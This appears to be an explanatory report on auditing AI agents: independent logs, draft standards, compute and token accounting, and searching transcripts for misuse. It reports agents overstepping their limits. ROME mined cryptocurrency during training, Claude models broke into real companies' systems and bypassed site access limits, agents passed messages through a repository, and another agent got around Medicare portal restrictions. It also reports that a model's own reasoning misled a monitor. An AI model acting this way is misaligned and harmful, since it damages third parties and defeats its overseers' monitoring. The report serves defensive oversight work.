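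Isolation can disrupt the work, too. When Dai and colleagues repeated their aider test in an isolated network, the harness could not download a file of model settings and fell back to a much lower limit on reply length. Seven runs ended after one call, so the researchers set the limit by hand and started again. Staff who meet failures like this may be tempted to open an exception in the network, creating an unmonitored route.

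#### Shared accounts

When an account is shared, the service's record doesn't establish who acted, as with the fourth email in Zhao and colleagues' case. Giving each agent its own card, mailbox and login solves most of this problem. Kuehlewind and Birkholz would also give each agent its own short-lived credential, tied to a key that the agent generates and keeps, and label the account as belonging to an AI agent so that services can distinguish the agent from a person.

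When an agent hands part of its task to another agent, a seller's record might name only the last agent in the chain, and the auditor would not know whose instructions that agent was carrying out. Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose recording each handover along with the permissions it passed on, and preventing later agents from removing earlier ones from the chain.

#### Missing identifiers

Two records are much easier to match if they share a reference number. Without one, the auditor has to rely on times, amounts and names, and two similar purchases on the same day may be impossible to tell apart. Kuehlewind and Birkholz call their shared identifier a *trace identifier*, and each record would also refer to the event that led to it.

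The agent passes this identifier on to the services it calls, so a faulty or dishonest agent could omit it or substitute another. An auditor who asks a seller only for records with the right identifier would miss purchases that lack it. Asking for all activity on the agent's account or card during the period is safer.

#### One administrator over both records

Two records in separate systems are not independent if the same person or program can change both. Dai and colleagues found this weakness in their own early set-up, where the harnesses inherited the password to the ledger's database and could have added entries to it, though none of the five did. For the later runs, they gave the writers of the two records separate accounts with different permissions, but the database's owner could still have disabled the protections.

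The provider's copies addressed this because the operator could not change them. An AI company investigating agents that run on its own models and computers lacks this remedy, because it is both the provider and the operator. In that case, a payment processor or another outside business may hold the only independent record.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that anyone who describes a record as "verified" also say who verified it, what evidence they used, and how separate they are from whoever took the action. If the verifier can't be completely independent, the description should list what the two share. For the firm's project, it might read "checked against the operator's own gateway log; the same administrator manages both".

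### What the draft standards require

Developers who want to build such records have few agreed formats to follow. Two proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force take different approaches, but both are working drafts that their writers can still change or abandon.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) sets out a format for individual log entries. It lets an agent write its own log at the two lowest of five "trust levels", which describe how thoroughly others have verified the agent's identity. In that case, the first entry should state that the agent is recording itself. At higher levels, a separate component should write the log and sign it with its own key. This could be a gateway that the agent's traffic passes through, a program that runs beside the agent, or an outside monitor.

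Two details weaken this rule. It uses "should", which in internet standards permits exceptions, rather than "must", which does not. It also requires the component to be independent of the agent, but not of the operator. Sharif argues that an independent component has no incentive to omit or alter records. That is reasonable if the agent is the suspect, but an operator that overcharges for GPU time has an incentive to alter its own gateway's log.

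The monitor Sharif describes also relies on notices of the agent's actions. If the harness sends those notices, the monitor's log will lack any action the harness fails to report. A gateway avoids this problem as long as the agent has no other route, because the request itself has to pass through the gateway.

Sharif's draft is stronger on timing. For systems the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, it would require an entry before any action that moves money or changes something outside the agent, followed by a second entry with the result. If the agent crashes halfway through a purchase, the first entry remains, and the auditor knows to ask the seller what happened. An entry written only afterwards cannot show that anyone checked the purchase before it went through.

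The log's writer has to label each entry as made before or after the action. A dishonest writer could label a late entry as an early one, which the draft forbids but cannot prevent. Comparing an outside timestamp on the entry with the seller's record of the order would expose the false label, but the draft makes such timestamps optional.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose a separate auditing service, whereas Sharif improves a single log. The service would collect the records that the user, the agent and the outside service each keep, and register the important ones in a public log. Their draft also allows one organisation to take on several of these roles. The computer that runs the agent may also do the recording, which is simpler but lets the recorder collude with the agent. To address this, they suggest either using an independent recorder or registering records promptly in the public log.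 Only an independent recorder would help against a false or missing entry.

A buyer choosing between suppliers that follow these drafts would still need to ask who runs the recorder. Sharif's format helps by including a field for the component that wrote each entry, but the buyer can't tell from a gateway's name who can administer it.

### Privacy and retention

A second record also creates a second copy of whatever the agent handled. Dai and colleagues' ledger contained every message to the model. In a business, those messages could include customer details, salaries or legal advice. A fuller record is more useful in an investigation, but a leak could also do more damage.

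Sharif's draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log, which stores hashes of them instead. An auditor who obtains the original document can hash it to confirm that it is the one the agent used. But the auditor cannot tell from a hash alone which seller the agent paid, so they also need the original details, which the draft would keep in a separate system.

Hashes also make reconciliation more likely to fail when two records store the same text differently. One harness in Dai and colleagues' study shortened long files in its records, and another removed line endings. A person, or a program with suitable rules, can recognise two versions of the same text, but their hashes are completely different. Hashing also doesn't reliably hide short values. Someone who knows that a hash stands for a purchase of less than $2,000 can hash every possible amount until one matches.

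Encryption can limit who reads the details. Figuera would encrypt each receipt for the agent's owner, though an owner who loses the key can no longer read the records. Kuehlewind and Birkholz would allow encryption for a particular auditor. They warn that the existence of a record can be revealing even when its contents are hidden, and that services sharing a trace identifier could use it to piece together a person's activities. They suggest giving each service a different identifier, which protects privacy but requires the auditor to have a key to link the identifiers.

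Different readers also need different parts of the record. *When Agents Act Unwatched* would give developers the detailed steps and errors, and auditors the policies, credentials and software versions. Someone affected by an action would receive only the part that concerns them, with the reason given for the action, the provider responsible and how to seek redress. For the firm's purchases, the auditor could start with sellers, amounts, times and grants, and ask for the full conversation only where these disagree.

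Both records have to be kept long enough to be compared. Sharif recommends keeping logs for at least 12 months after a session for high-risk systems and six months for others. If the operator keeps its log for a year but the cloud provider deletes its usage data after 90 days, the auditor can reconcile only the last 90 days. Before the work starts, a principal should therefore find out how long each outside party keeps its records, and plan to export them if that period is too short.

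Keeping records longer creates a legal risk. Office 365 for IT Pros relays a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if records show Copilot consulted certain files, an opponent in a lawsuit may demand those files, even ones Copilot opened only briefly during a search.

Privacy law may also require an organisation to delete personal data from a log. Sharif handles this with a *tombstone*, a replacement entry that keeps the original's identifier, time and hash and gives the reason for the deletion. The new entry no longer fits the hash chain, so software that checks the log has to accept the break. An operator could exploit this by deleting the record of a purchase it wants to hide and citing privacy. To prevent that, someone outside the operator's control could approve each deletion and keep a record of the seller, amount and grant for as long as the purchase could be disputed.

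## Accounting for computing time, tokens and money

An auditor can match a log line by line only against a record that lists each event, and a cloud provider's meter may count hours without recording which job used them. But because jobs consume GPU-hours, dollars and tokens, the auditor can still compare the log's totals with the amounts used. If the agent left a job out of the log, the meter will include hours that the log doesn't, even if nobody knows what the job was.

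### The balance test

The method comes from nuclear safeguards. IAEA (2022), the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, sets it out in its *Safeguards Glossary*. Inspectors calculate the *material unaccounted for*, or MUF, over a period:

MUF = (*PB* + *X* − *Y*) − *PE*

Here *PB* is the stock at the beginning, *X* is what came in, *Y* is what went out and *PE* is the stock the plant measures at the end. The part in brackets is the ending stock expected from the records.

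Nobody can store computing time, so there is no stock at either end. A GPU-hour is either used or lost, and the balance becomes

unaccounted hours = hours supplied − recorded use − measured idle time

Suppose the forecasting project leaves these figures instead of the tidy ones given earlier:

| Quantity | GPU-hours | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied (64 GPUs × 24 hours × 30 days) | 46,080 | Cloud provider's rental record |
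| Recorded use | 43,500 | Harness log |
| Measured idle time | 1,900 | Cloud provider's meter |
| Unaccounted | 680 | |

The missing 680 hours are almost what one GPU would supply in a month (720), but some of the gap may be measurement error. A meter that samples each chip once a minute will mismeasure short pauses, and the harness may start timing a job after the chip has begun loading data. For similar reasons, the IAEA expects a non-zero balance for powders and liquids, and checks whether measurement uncertainty could explain the MUF. For material in countable items, the balance should be zero, and any difference needs investigating.

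Suppose that when nothing is missing, the balance is typically off by 461 GPU-hours, or 1 per cent of the supply. This typical error is called the standard error. The IAEA expects the same uncertainty, 1 per cent, at a plutonium reprocessing plant, but 0.2 per cent for uranium enrichment and 25 per cent for a waste store. An auditor would have to measure the standard error for GPUs, for example by running jobs of known length.

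The 680 missing hours are about 1.5 standard errors. US rules for holders of weapons-usable material, in eCFR's *Nuclear material control and accounting for strategic special nuclear material*, require an investigation when a stocktaking difference exceeds both three standard errors and a minimum weight. Three standard errors would be 1,383 GPU-hours, so the firm's gap is too small to require an investigation by that standard. If errors follow a normal distribution, a project with no misuse would have a gap of 680 hours or more in about one month out of 14.

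The agent could still have diverted computing time. A gap of 680 hours is about three times as likely when someone has diverted one GPU all month as when nobody has diverted anything. If 1 per cent of projects involved a diversion of that size, this gap would raise the probability that this project did to about 3 per cent, which might justify a closer look but not an accusation.

### Diversion below the threshold

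With an alarm at 1,383 hours, the chance of catching a diversion depends heavily on its size:

| GPUs diverted all month | Hours diverted | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.1% |
| One | 720 | 7.5% |
| Two | 1,440 | 55% |
| Three | 2,160 | 95% |

The firm would do better to base the threshold on the loss it wants to detect. The eCFR's definition of an alarm threshold combines the required chance of detecting a given loss with the standard deviation of the test. To have a 95 per cent chance of detecting one diverted GPU with the alarm still at three standard errors, the firm would need to cut the standard error from 461 hours to about 155.

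Poor measurement therefore benefits anyone who wants to divert resources, including an operator who maintains the measuring software. The US rules limit the problem by requiring a standard error below 0.1 per cent of the active inventory. If the firm's balance had a standard error of 46 hours (0.1 per cent of its supply), the same 680 missing hours would be nearly 15 standard errors. A principal could write a maximum standard error into the contract before work starts.

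A short burst of misuse can also go unnoticed in a monthly total. If someone diverted all 64 GPUs for ten hours, they would use 640 GPU-hours, too little to trigger the monthly alarm. But that is 42 per cent of a day's supply, so a daily balance with a 1 per cent error would easily reveal it. The IAEA describes a similar practice, near real time accountancy, in which plants keep inventories detailed enough to close the balance more often than once a year.

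Slow diversion calls for adding up many periods instead. If someone diverts one GPU full-time, the expected gap grows by 720 GPU-hours a month. Independent errors partly cancel out, so their combined standard error grows only with the square root of the number of months. After four months, the expected gap is 2,880 GPU-hours and the standard error is 922, so the gap is just over three standard errors. US nuclear plants must run this kind of trend analysis on successive test results.

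Adding up periods doesn't help if the error is always in the same direction. A meter that under-reads by 1 per cent adds another 461 hours of error every month, so the total error grows as fast as the diversion and could be mistaken for it. If the meter over-reads, the error could hide the diversion. The firm could calibrate against a known quantity by running a test job on a fixed number of GPUs for exactly 100 hours, checking what the meter and the harness report, and correcting for the difference.

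### Keeping the meter out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit the idle time can make any balance equal zero. If it relabels the 680 missing hours as idle, the balance becomes 46,080 − 43,500 − 2,580 = 0. The idle figure should therefore come from an independent record. US federal regulations (eCFR) apply the same principle to nuclear plants, which must keep accounting independent of production and have checks that can detect falsified records, including some cases where two people collude.

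However, an outside meter can't verify what the chips were used for. The agent could hide 680 hours of other use by adding them to the logged lengths of genuine training jobs, and the log's total would still match the meter's. To detect this, the auditor could rerun a few of the logged jobs and time them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)*, which considers how an AI developer could show that it was keeping to an international agreement, suggests partial re-running for a similar purpose.

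The operator might reply that the original jobs ran slowly. One version of the balance in *Verifying International Agreements on AI (2025)* assumes that the operator ran its declared work efficiently. An auditor using that assumption would have to count waste as unexplained use, so the firm and the operator should agree on an expected speed in advance.

An operator that owns its computers may have no cloud provider to supply an independent reading. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a meter for this situation. A Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a power cable, measured the current going into a GPU without relying on the GPU's software. The researchers first recorded the current during the declared work to learn its normal pattern, then looked for departures from it.

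The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within a declared workload of *inference*, the running of a finished model. The median delay was three seconds. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That rate would produce about 80 false alarms per GPU per month, although one alarm is too few for a reliable rate.

The first recording was the weak point. When it left out idle periods, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of declared idle time, so the mistake was obvious. But if the operator secretly ran training during the recording, the monitor could later accept hidden training without raising an alarm on declared work. Someone other than the operator therefore needs to control both the recording and the coil.

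### Balancing the card

Dollars are countable, so the card needs no allowance for measurement error. Suppose the harness log shows the two approved purchases, for 1,200 and 350 dollars, and the issuer reports how much of the limit is left:

| | Dollars |
|---|---|
| Card limit | 2,000 |
| Purchases in the harness log | 1,550 |
| Credit left, according to the card issuer | 395 |
| Unaccounted | 55 |

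The difference comes from two charges on the issuer's statement, a 36-dollar foreign-transaction fee on the weather data and a 19-dollar charge from a mapping service. The agent had signed up for a free trial of the mapping service, which became a paid subscription. The fee is a cost of an approved purchase, but the subscription breaks the purchasing policy unless it has its own grant.

An agent can misuse money and still leave a zero balance or matching totals. If the software seller refunds the 350-dollar licence and the agent spends 350 dollars elsewhere without approval, the remaining credit is the same as if neither had happened.

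### The ROME incident

A different kind of outside record revealed a real diversion of computing time. *Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of ROME, an AI model built to act as an agent. The training included reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic resembled attempts to reach internal systems, and some resembled cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform calculations to earn digital money. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs.

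The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its system measurements and training traces. The unusual traffic coincided with particular episodes in which the agent called tools and ran code, and the model's logs showed it initiating those actions. Nobody had asked the agent to mine cryptocurrency, and its tasks did not require mining. Wang and colleagues report that the agent diverted GPU capacity from training and increased costs, but they don't say how many GPU-hours it used.

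The firewall alerts showed that something was wrong, but they were equally consistent with an intruder, and an investigator who had nothing else might have spent weeks looking for an outside attacker. The traces connected the traffic to the agent, but no one had noticed that evidence earlier. Without the alerts, an investigator would have had no particular reason to look at those episodes.

A balance test might well have missed the mining. The mining took place during training episodes, so the accounts could have recorded its GPU-hours as training. A balance would have been more useful for estimating the loss once the team knew which episodes to examine.

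The firewall was independent of the agent, but an Alibaba company ran it. The public account of the incident also comes from the team that trained the model, though that team had little obvious reason to invent an embarrassing failure.

### When the balance closes but the purpose is wrong

The most serious limit of the balance test is that, like the meter, it does not measure what the GPUs were used for. If the operator used all 64 of the firm's GPUs for a week on another client's model and logged the jobs as forecasting, the misuse would total 64 × 24 × 7 = 10,752 GPU-hours. The balance would still show 43,500 hours of recorded use, 1,900 idle and 680 unaccounted for.

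One response is to treat logged hours as unexplained until someone has verified them. Researchers who study arms-control agreements for AI call this *compute accounting*. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the operator has to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain to carry out a violation. If the firm's auditor verified 30,000 hours of forecasting jobs, 14,180 hours would be neither verified nor idle. That would be more than enough for the other client's model, so the auditor would need to verify more jobs before ruling it out.

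Verification is difficult because chips perform similar basic arithmetic for most AI work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using outside sensors to check whether power use or data traffic matches the pattern expected from a declared job. The supply-current experiment supports this idea for detecting training hidden among inference, but it did not test the harder problem of telling one client's training job from another's.

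Ruling out a particular misuse may be easier. In the arms-control case, limits on the connections between chips can make a large training run infeasible, whatever the operator declares. The firm could similarly prevent the GPUs from reaching any storage outside the project. The operator could then train on another client's files only by first copying them into the project, where the firm could find them.

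#### What tool records can catch

Records of an agent's tool calls contain more information about what resources were used for than a meter does. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) tested how much such records can reveal. In their scheme, the company providing an agent makes specific promises, such as never paying an unlisted seller, and sets money aside. The user receives a payment if a check of the recorded tool calls shows that the agent broke a promise.

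Their software detected at least one violation in 451 (63.6 per cent) of the 709 runs that contained violations, and raised false alarms in 6.7 per cent of the 298 runs that did not. When they changed the software around some agents to record permissions and other details in a fixed format, detection rose to 79.8 per cent and false alarms to 7.4 per cent.

The averages combine tests with very different results. In AgentDojo, where attackers tried to make agents do things like send them money, the original records were enough to detect 92 to 94 per cent of successful attacks. In a test of customer-service agents, where many rules were about things like getting a customer's confirmation, the detection rate was 16 to 19 per cent with the original records and about 60 per cent with the better ones. Language models labelled the customer-service runs, and agreed with people on 27 of the 30 runs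 that people also checked.

Hua and colleagues also considered what their method would have caught in nine reported incidents. Payments were the easiest to catch. A stranger asked one agent, Lobstar Wilde, for about 320 dollars' worth of cryptocurrency, and it sent an amount its operator estimated at about 450,000 dollars. A recorded amount and a spending cap would be enough to identify that as a violation, whatever the agent's reason.

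In the ROME case, checking the agent's records against a list of approved destinations could have flagged its unauthorised outside connection, if the tool recorded the destination. This check would not have caught a connection made inside a general-purpose command, or the GPU use itself, unless a tool call recorded it. A record of a command shows what the agent asked the computer to run, but not everything the computer then did.

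In another of the nine incidents, agents used a software repository to pass messages between separate tasks. OpenAI had given them access to it so that they could download packages. A list of approved destinations would not have helped, because the repository was on it. Hua and colleagues suggest a promise to read from the repository but not write to it. This would require a record of each operation as well as the destination.

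That rule works because downloading, the permitted purpose, needs only one kind of operation. Training a forecasting model requires the same operations as training another client's model, so no similar rule could distinguish them. All these results also assume that the provider installs the recorder correctly and that the agent can't bypass it.

### Token bills that customers cannot check

The company that bills for tokens usually also counts them. This complicates an audit, even though tokens look easier to check than GPU-hours because each call to a model uses a whole number of them. If the forecasting operator passes on its model provider's charges, the firm is relying on two businesses that could each profit from a higher count.

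A customer cannot always verify the number of tokens a provider reports, even with the full text. A model might produce "electricity" as one token, but a provider could report it as two, "electric" and "ity". The text would look the same and cost twice as much. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, and providers may bill for all of it while showing the customer only a summary.

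#### A test that accumulates evidence

Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed a test for the case where the text is visible. It requires a trusted auditor with access to the model's probabilities for each next token. The auditor proceeds as follows:

1. Send the provider a prompt, and receive the text and the tokens it reports.
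2. Use the model's probabilities to estimate how many tokens it would use, on average, to write exactly that text.
3. Subtract the estimate from the reported number to get the excess, *E*.
4. Update a running score, *M*, which starts at 1.
5. Flag the provider if the score exceeds 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of flagging an honest provider. Otherwise, send another prompt.

The score after output *i* is

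*M*ᵢ = *M*ᵢ₋₁ × (1 + λ*E*ᵢ)

where λ sets how strongly each output affects the score. It has to be small enough that the score of an honest provider never becomes negative.

The score works like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and keeps betting that the provider over-reports. If the provider is honest, the excess averages zero and the bets are fair, so the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. Since 20 is the threshold when α is 0.05, the auditor can check after every output and still keep the overall risk of a false accusation to at most 5 per cent.

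Persistent over-reporting makes the score grow quickly. With λ at 0.07, the value used for one of the models, an excess of exactly three tokens per output would multiply the score by 1.21 with each output, and the score would pass 20 after 16 outputs. An excess of one token per output would take 45 outputs. Real outputs vary, so actual audits would take more or fewer.

In simulations with models from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families, the test detected dishonest providers after fewer than about 70 outputs. It never flagged an honest provider in 150 audits of each of three simulated providers. Artola Velasco and colleagues did not audit any real company. They note that the test can also use reports that customers saved earlier, so a provider can't avoid detection by becoming honest when the audit begins.

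#### How a provider could pass the audit

Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, took the part of a dishonest provider and tried to defeat this test and two others. All three failed to flag substantial over-reporting:

| Audit | What it checks | Average over-reporting that passed |
|---|---|---|
| CoIn | Whether the reasoning that the provider submits is close in meaning to the answer | 1,469% |
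| PALACE | Whether the count fits a prediction based on the prompt and answer | 247% |
| Artola Velasco and colleagues' test | Whether reported counts exceed the expected counts over many outputs | 51% |

An increase of 1,469 per cent would raise an honest 100-dollar charge for reasoning to about 1,569 dollars. CoIn missed the inflation because a passage can be relevant to an answer even if the model never produced it, or produced it only once. Small changes were enough to get past a check that rejected exact repeats, and the most effective version still inflated the count by 985 per cent.

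PALACE bases its predictions partly on data that the provider supplies, so the provider can raise the predictions as well as the bill. The 247 per cent figure comes from tampering with that data.

The sequential test failed because a provider can slightly under-report most outputs, which pushes the score far below 1 and leaves room for a few very large over-reports. The total bill rises, but the score stays under 20. Artola Velasco and colleagues guarantee eventual detection only for a fixed reporting policy, and under some settings only if the excess does not vary too much. The limit on false accusations still holds, so a flag from the test remains meaningful, but a pass is much weaker evidence.

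Hoque and colleagues also found that the estimated counts were too high on several collections of existing text, which gave a dishonest provider more room to over-report. This may partly reflect the choice of data, because the proof that the estimates are fair on average assumes that the audited model wrote the text. The strategy of mixing small under-reports with large over-reports doesn't depend on the estimates being too high.

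These experiments on public data show that a mathematically careful audit can still fail when the audited party supplies the evidence. They don't show that any company inflates its bills. Hoque and colleagues conclude that the count needs to come from something the provider doesn't control, such as protected hardware or a third party that runs the request again. Hardware that only counts tokens would settle disputes over visible text. For hidden reasoning, the hardware would also have to verify that the model generated the text, since a provider could otherwise give it padding to count.

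#### Matching the bill to the calls

A bill can be wrong even when the count for each call is accurate. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, consider agents that reach models through a broker, a business that chooses a provider for each call. The broker could overcharge by billing one call twice and leaving out a cheaper one. Every receipt would still be genuine, and the receipts would still add up to the total.

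The TokenProv system starts with the user's signed limits on calls, tokens and spending. When the provider accepts a call, the broker and the provider both sign a receipt. Either can send it directly to the auditor, who requires exactly one receipt for each accepted call and recalculates the bill. If the user authorised two calls and the agent made three, the third would show up as a breach of the limit.

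TokenProv rejected all 1,600 dishonest bills and records in a test where every signature was valid. It added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing to each request in the version where providers only sign their receipts. But a signature only commits the provider to the count it reported. To verify that count, the system needs protected hardware or a mathematical proof that the provider processed the request as described. The provider can postpone the proof until an audit, which avoids most of the delay during normal use.

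Du and colleagues prove that an accepted bill is correct only relative to the authenticated evidence. If the broker and the provider both withhold the record of a call, the auditor has no record to match. The scheme also needs providers to take part. Until they do, the firm can check the number of calls on its bill against the harness log and recount any visible text, but it cannot determine whether it paid the right amount for hidden reasoning.

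## Finding misuse in very large logs

People can find misuse in a complete and accurate log only if they search for the right signs. In 2026 Anthropic found evidence that its own models had broken into real companies' systems. Anthropic had held the transcripts containing this evidence for months, but nobody had searched them for signs of a break-in.

### How Anthropic searched its transcripts

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. This prompted Anthropic to check whether Claude had ever reached the internet from a test that was supposed to be offline, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

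The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. Among 141,006 runs, Anthropic found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Three organisations were affected. In four of the runs, Claude attacked the same company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

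Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. A letter from members of the US Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, criticised the company for taking roughly three months to detect it. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

Until then, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A random sample of 1 per cent would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including at least one of the six runs. A 95 per cent chance would have required a sample of about 55,000 runs, or 39 per cent of the total.

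The first search also missed some transcripts. It used an agentic search, in which a model decides where to look, partly because Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff came across another set of transcripts in which the model had internet access in August, while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that was due to investigate. The set included a fourth incident, from January. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its own target and tried to give up, but a fault in the test prevented it. It then broke into an outside system and read one person's personal information, stopping only when its computing budget ran out.

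The transcript of the January incident was not among the first 141,006, so reading those more carefully would not have revealed the incident. An examiner can reduce the risk of missing transcripts by getting a list of all runs from a separate source, such as the model provider's usage records, and checking that the search included a transcript for each run.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including those from model training, tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and agents working under other agents. It first flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9 per cent) with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

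### Sampling and false alarms

Suppose that misuse occurs in 1 of every 10,000 sessions. If *p* is that rate, the chance that *n* randomly chosen sessions include at least one case is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one session in 10,000 involves misuse, a reviewer who recognises every case needs to read about 30,000 sessions to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Dividing three by the rate of misuse is a quick way to get this number. A reviewer who spots only half of the cases would need to read about 60,000 sessions. Even if a perfect reviewer read 30,000 sessions and found nothing, a million similar sessions could still contain nearly 100 cases.

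An automated monitor can read every session, but when misuse is rare, most of its flags can be false alarms. Suppose a monitor catches 99 per cent of misuse, wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent sessions, and runs on a million sessions, 100 of which involve misuse. It flags 99 of those 100 along with 9,999 innocent sessions, so fewer than 1 flag in 100 is real. One person spending ten minutes on each flag would need about 42 working weeks to review them all.

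The examiner can start with the sessions where misuse is most likely. Suppose that 50,000 of the million sessions involve payments, credentials or outside network access, and that 80 of the 100 cases are among them. The rate of misuse in this group is 1 in 625, so a random sample of about 1,900 of these sessions has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case.

A second stage helps in a different way, by checking each flagged session more thoroughly. Suppose it confirms 95 per cent of the real cases it receives and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the false alarms:

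| Search | Sessions reviewed closely | Real cases found, out of 100 | False alarms left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor on all sessions | None | 99 | 9,999 |
| Monitor on all sessions, then second stage | 10,098 | 94 | 100 |
| Monitor on the riskiest 50,000 | None | 79 | 499 |
| Monitor on the riskiest 50,000, then second stage | 578 | 75 | 5 |

The smallest search leaves very little work for people, but it misses a quarter of the cases. Most of the missed cases are in the 950,000 sessions it never examined, where misuse is so rare that a random sample would need about 142,000 sessions to have a 95 per cent chance of including a case.

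The second stage will probably do worse in practice than these figures suggest. The innocent sessions that reach it are the ones the first stage flagged, and the second may flag them for the same reasons. The second stage also can't recover a case that the first stage missed, so the first stage should be set to miss as few cases as possible, even if it raises many false alarms.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Anthropic has used since June. After each response, Claude follows a short instruction to report whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm is involved, how urgently a person should review the conversation and whether Claude refused. The check takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

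On Claude Fable 5, the filter flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't count misuse that both missed. Zhang and colleagues report that the filter has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. The filter blocks nothing by itself, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, so it supplements the company's real-time safeguards.

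The filter is mainly meant to find people using Claude to do harm. If the agent itself is suspected of misuse, its assessment of its own conversation is a self-report and has the same weaknesses as its final report.

### What "no other cases" establishes

Anthropic's wider scan is good evidence that there were few other severe incidents of the kind it was designed to find. If the scan had an 80 per cent chance of catching each incident, independently of the rest, and there had been three others, the chance of missing all three would be less than 1 per cent.

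The 80 per cent figure is an assumption, however. The scan found all four known incidents, but a search that finds only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four before it ran the scan, so the test was not blind.

If reviewers read a random 300,000 of the 472 million transcripts that the first stage did not flag and found no misuse, about 4,700 cases could still remain. Anthropic could better estimate how many cases the scan misses by planting transcripts of varied, known incidents and counting how many the scan finds.

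The result also covers only misuse that the first stage could detect. An agent that opened a payroll database on an internal network, or used a week of GPU time for another client, might leave no public address in its transcript. The result from the 481 million transcripts is therefore no evidence about that kind of misuse.

The words "similar or worse severity" matter too. One month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four more kinds of behaviour on real websites:

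- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting sensitive forms
- working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes one test in which Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in a settings file that a local government's property map sends to every browser. The model used them to query the map's server directly and obtain data that normally costs money.

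Anthropic judged these cases much less severe than the break-ins and their real-world impact minimal, so they do not contradict the September finding. But at least one of them, a false tip to the police, dated from July, so "no other cases" did not mean that Claude had taken no other unauthorised actions.

### When a model's reasoning misleads the reviewer

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It based this heavily on Claude's written reasoning, in which Claude often described the real internet as part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements about them.

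Further tests weakened the original explanation. Researchers showed the results of Mythos 5's tool calls, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies were much more likely than the original to conclude that the systems were real. When the researchers edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet, it still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

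The same reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors, a model that reviews transcripts afterwards. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions during the incident. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and results, it flagged about 50 per cent.

Removing the reasoning can also make a monitor miss misuse. In another of the incidents, an internal research model realised that its target was real and described the harm it had done. Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the incident without that description. An examiner could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and review anything that either run flags. That would catch more misuse but could nearly double the false alarms.

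### How long discovery took

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got a much faster warning. According to its *Incident Report*, on 28 July 2026 its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff soon found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a public software project. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

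AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. Its staff noticed the misuse because an agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosts the software project. Misuse by an agent that used only ordinary connections might not have been noticed in this way. AISI acknowledges that monitoring designed for the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

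The traffic record showed that there was a problem but not how extensive it was. AISI therefore scanned the transcripts of all 122 runs automatically, and experts analysed them by hand. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. AISI didn't need to sample because there were so few runs.

Notice of an OpenAI agent's misuse of an Australian Medicare data portal took much longer to reach Services Australia, the government agency concerned. While researching government spending on medicines, the agent bypassed access restrictions and opened non-public files. Infosecurity Magazine dates the access to 18 June and the notice to 10 September, 84 days later.

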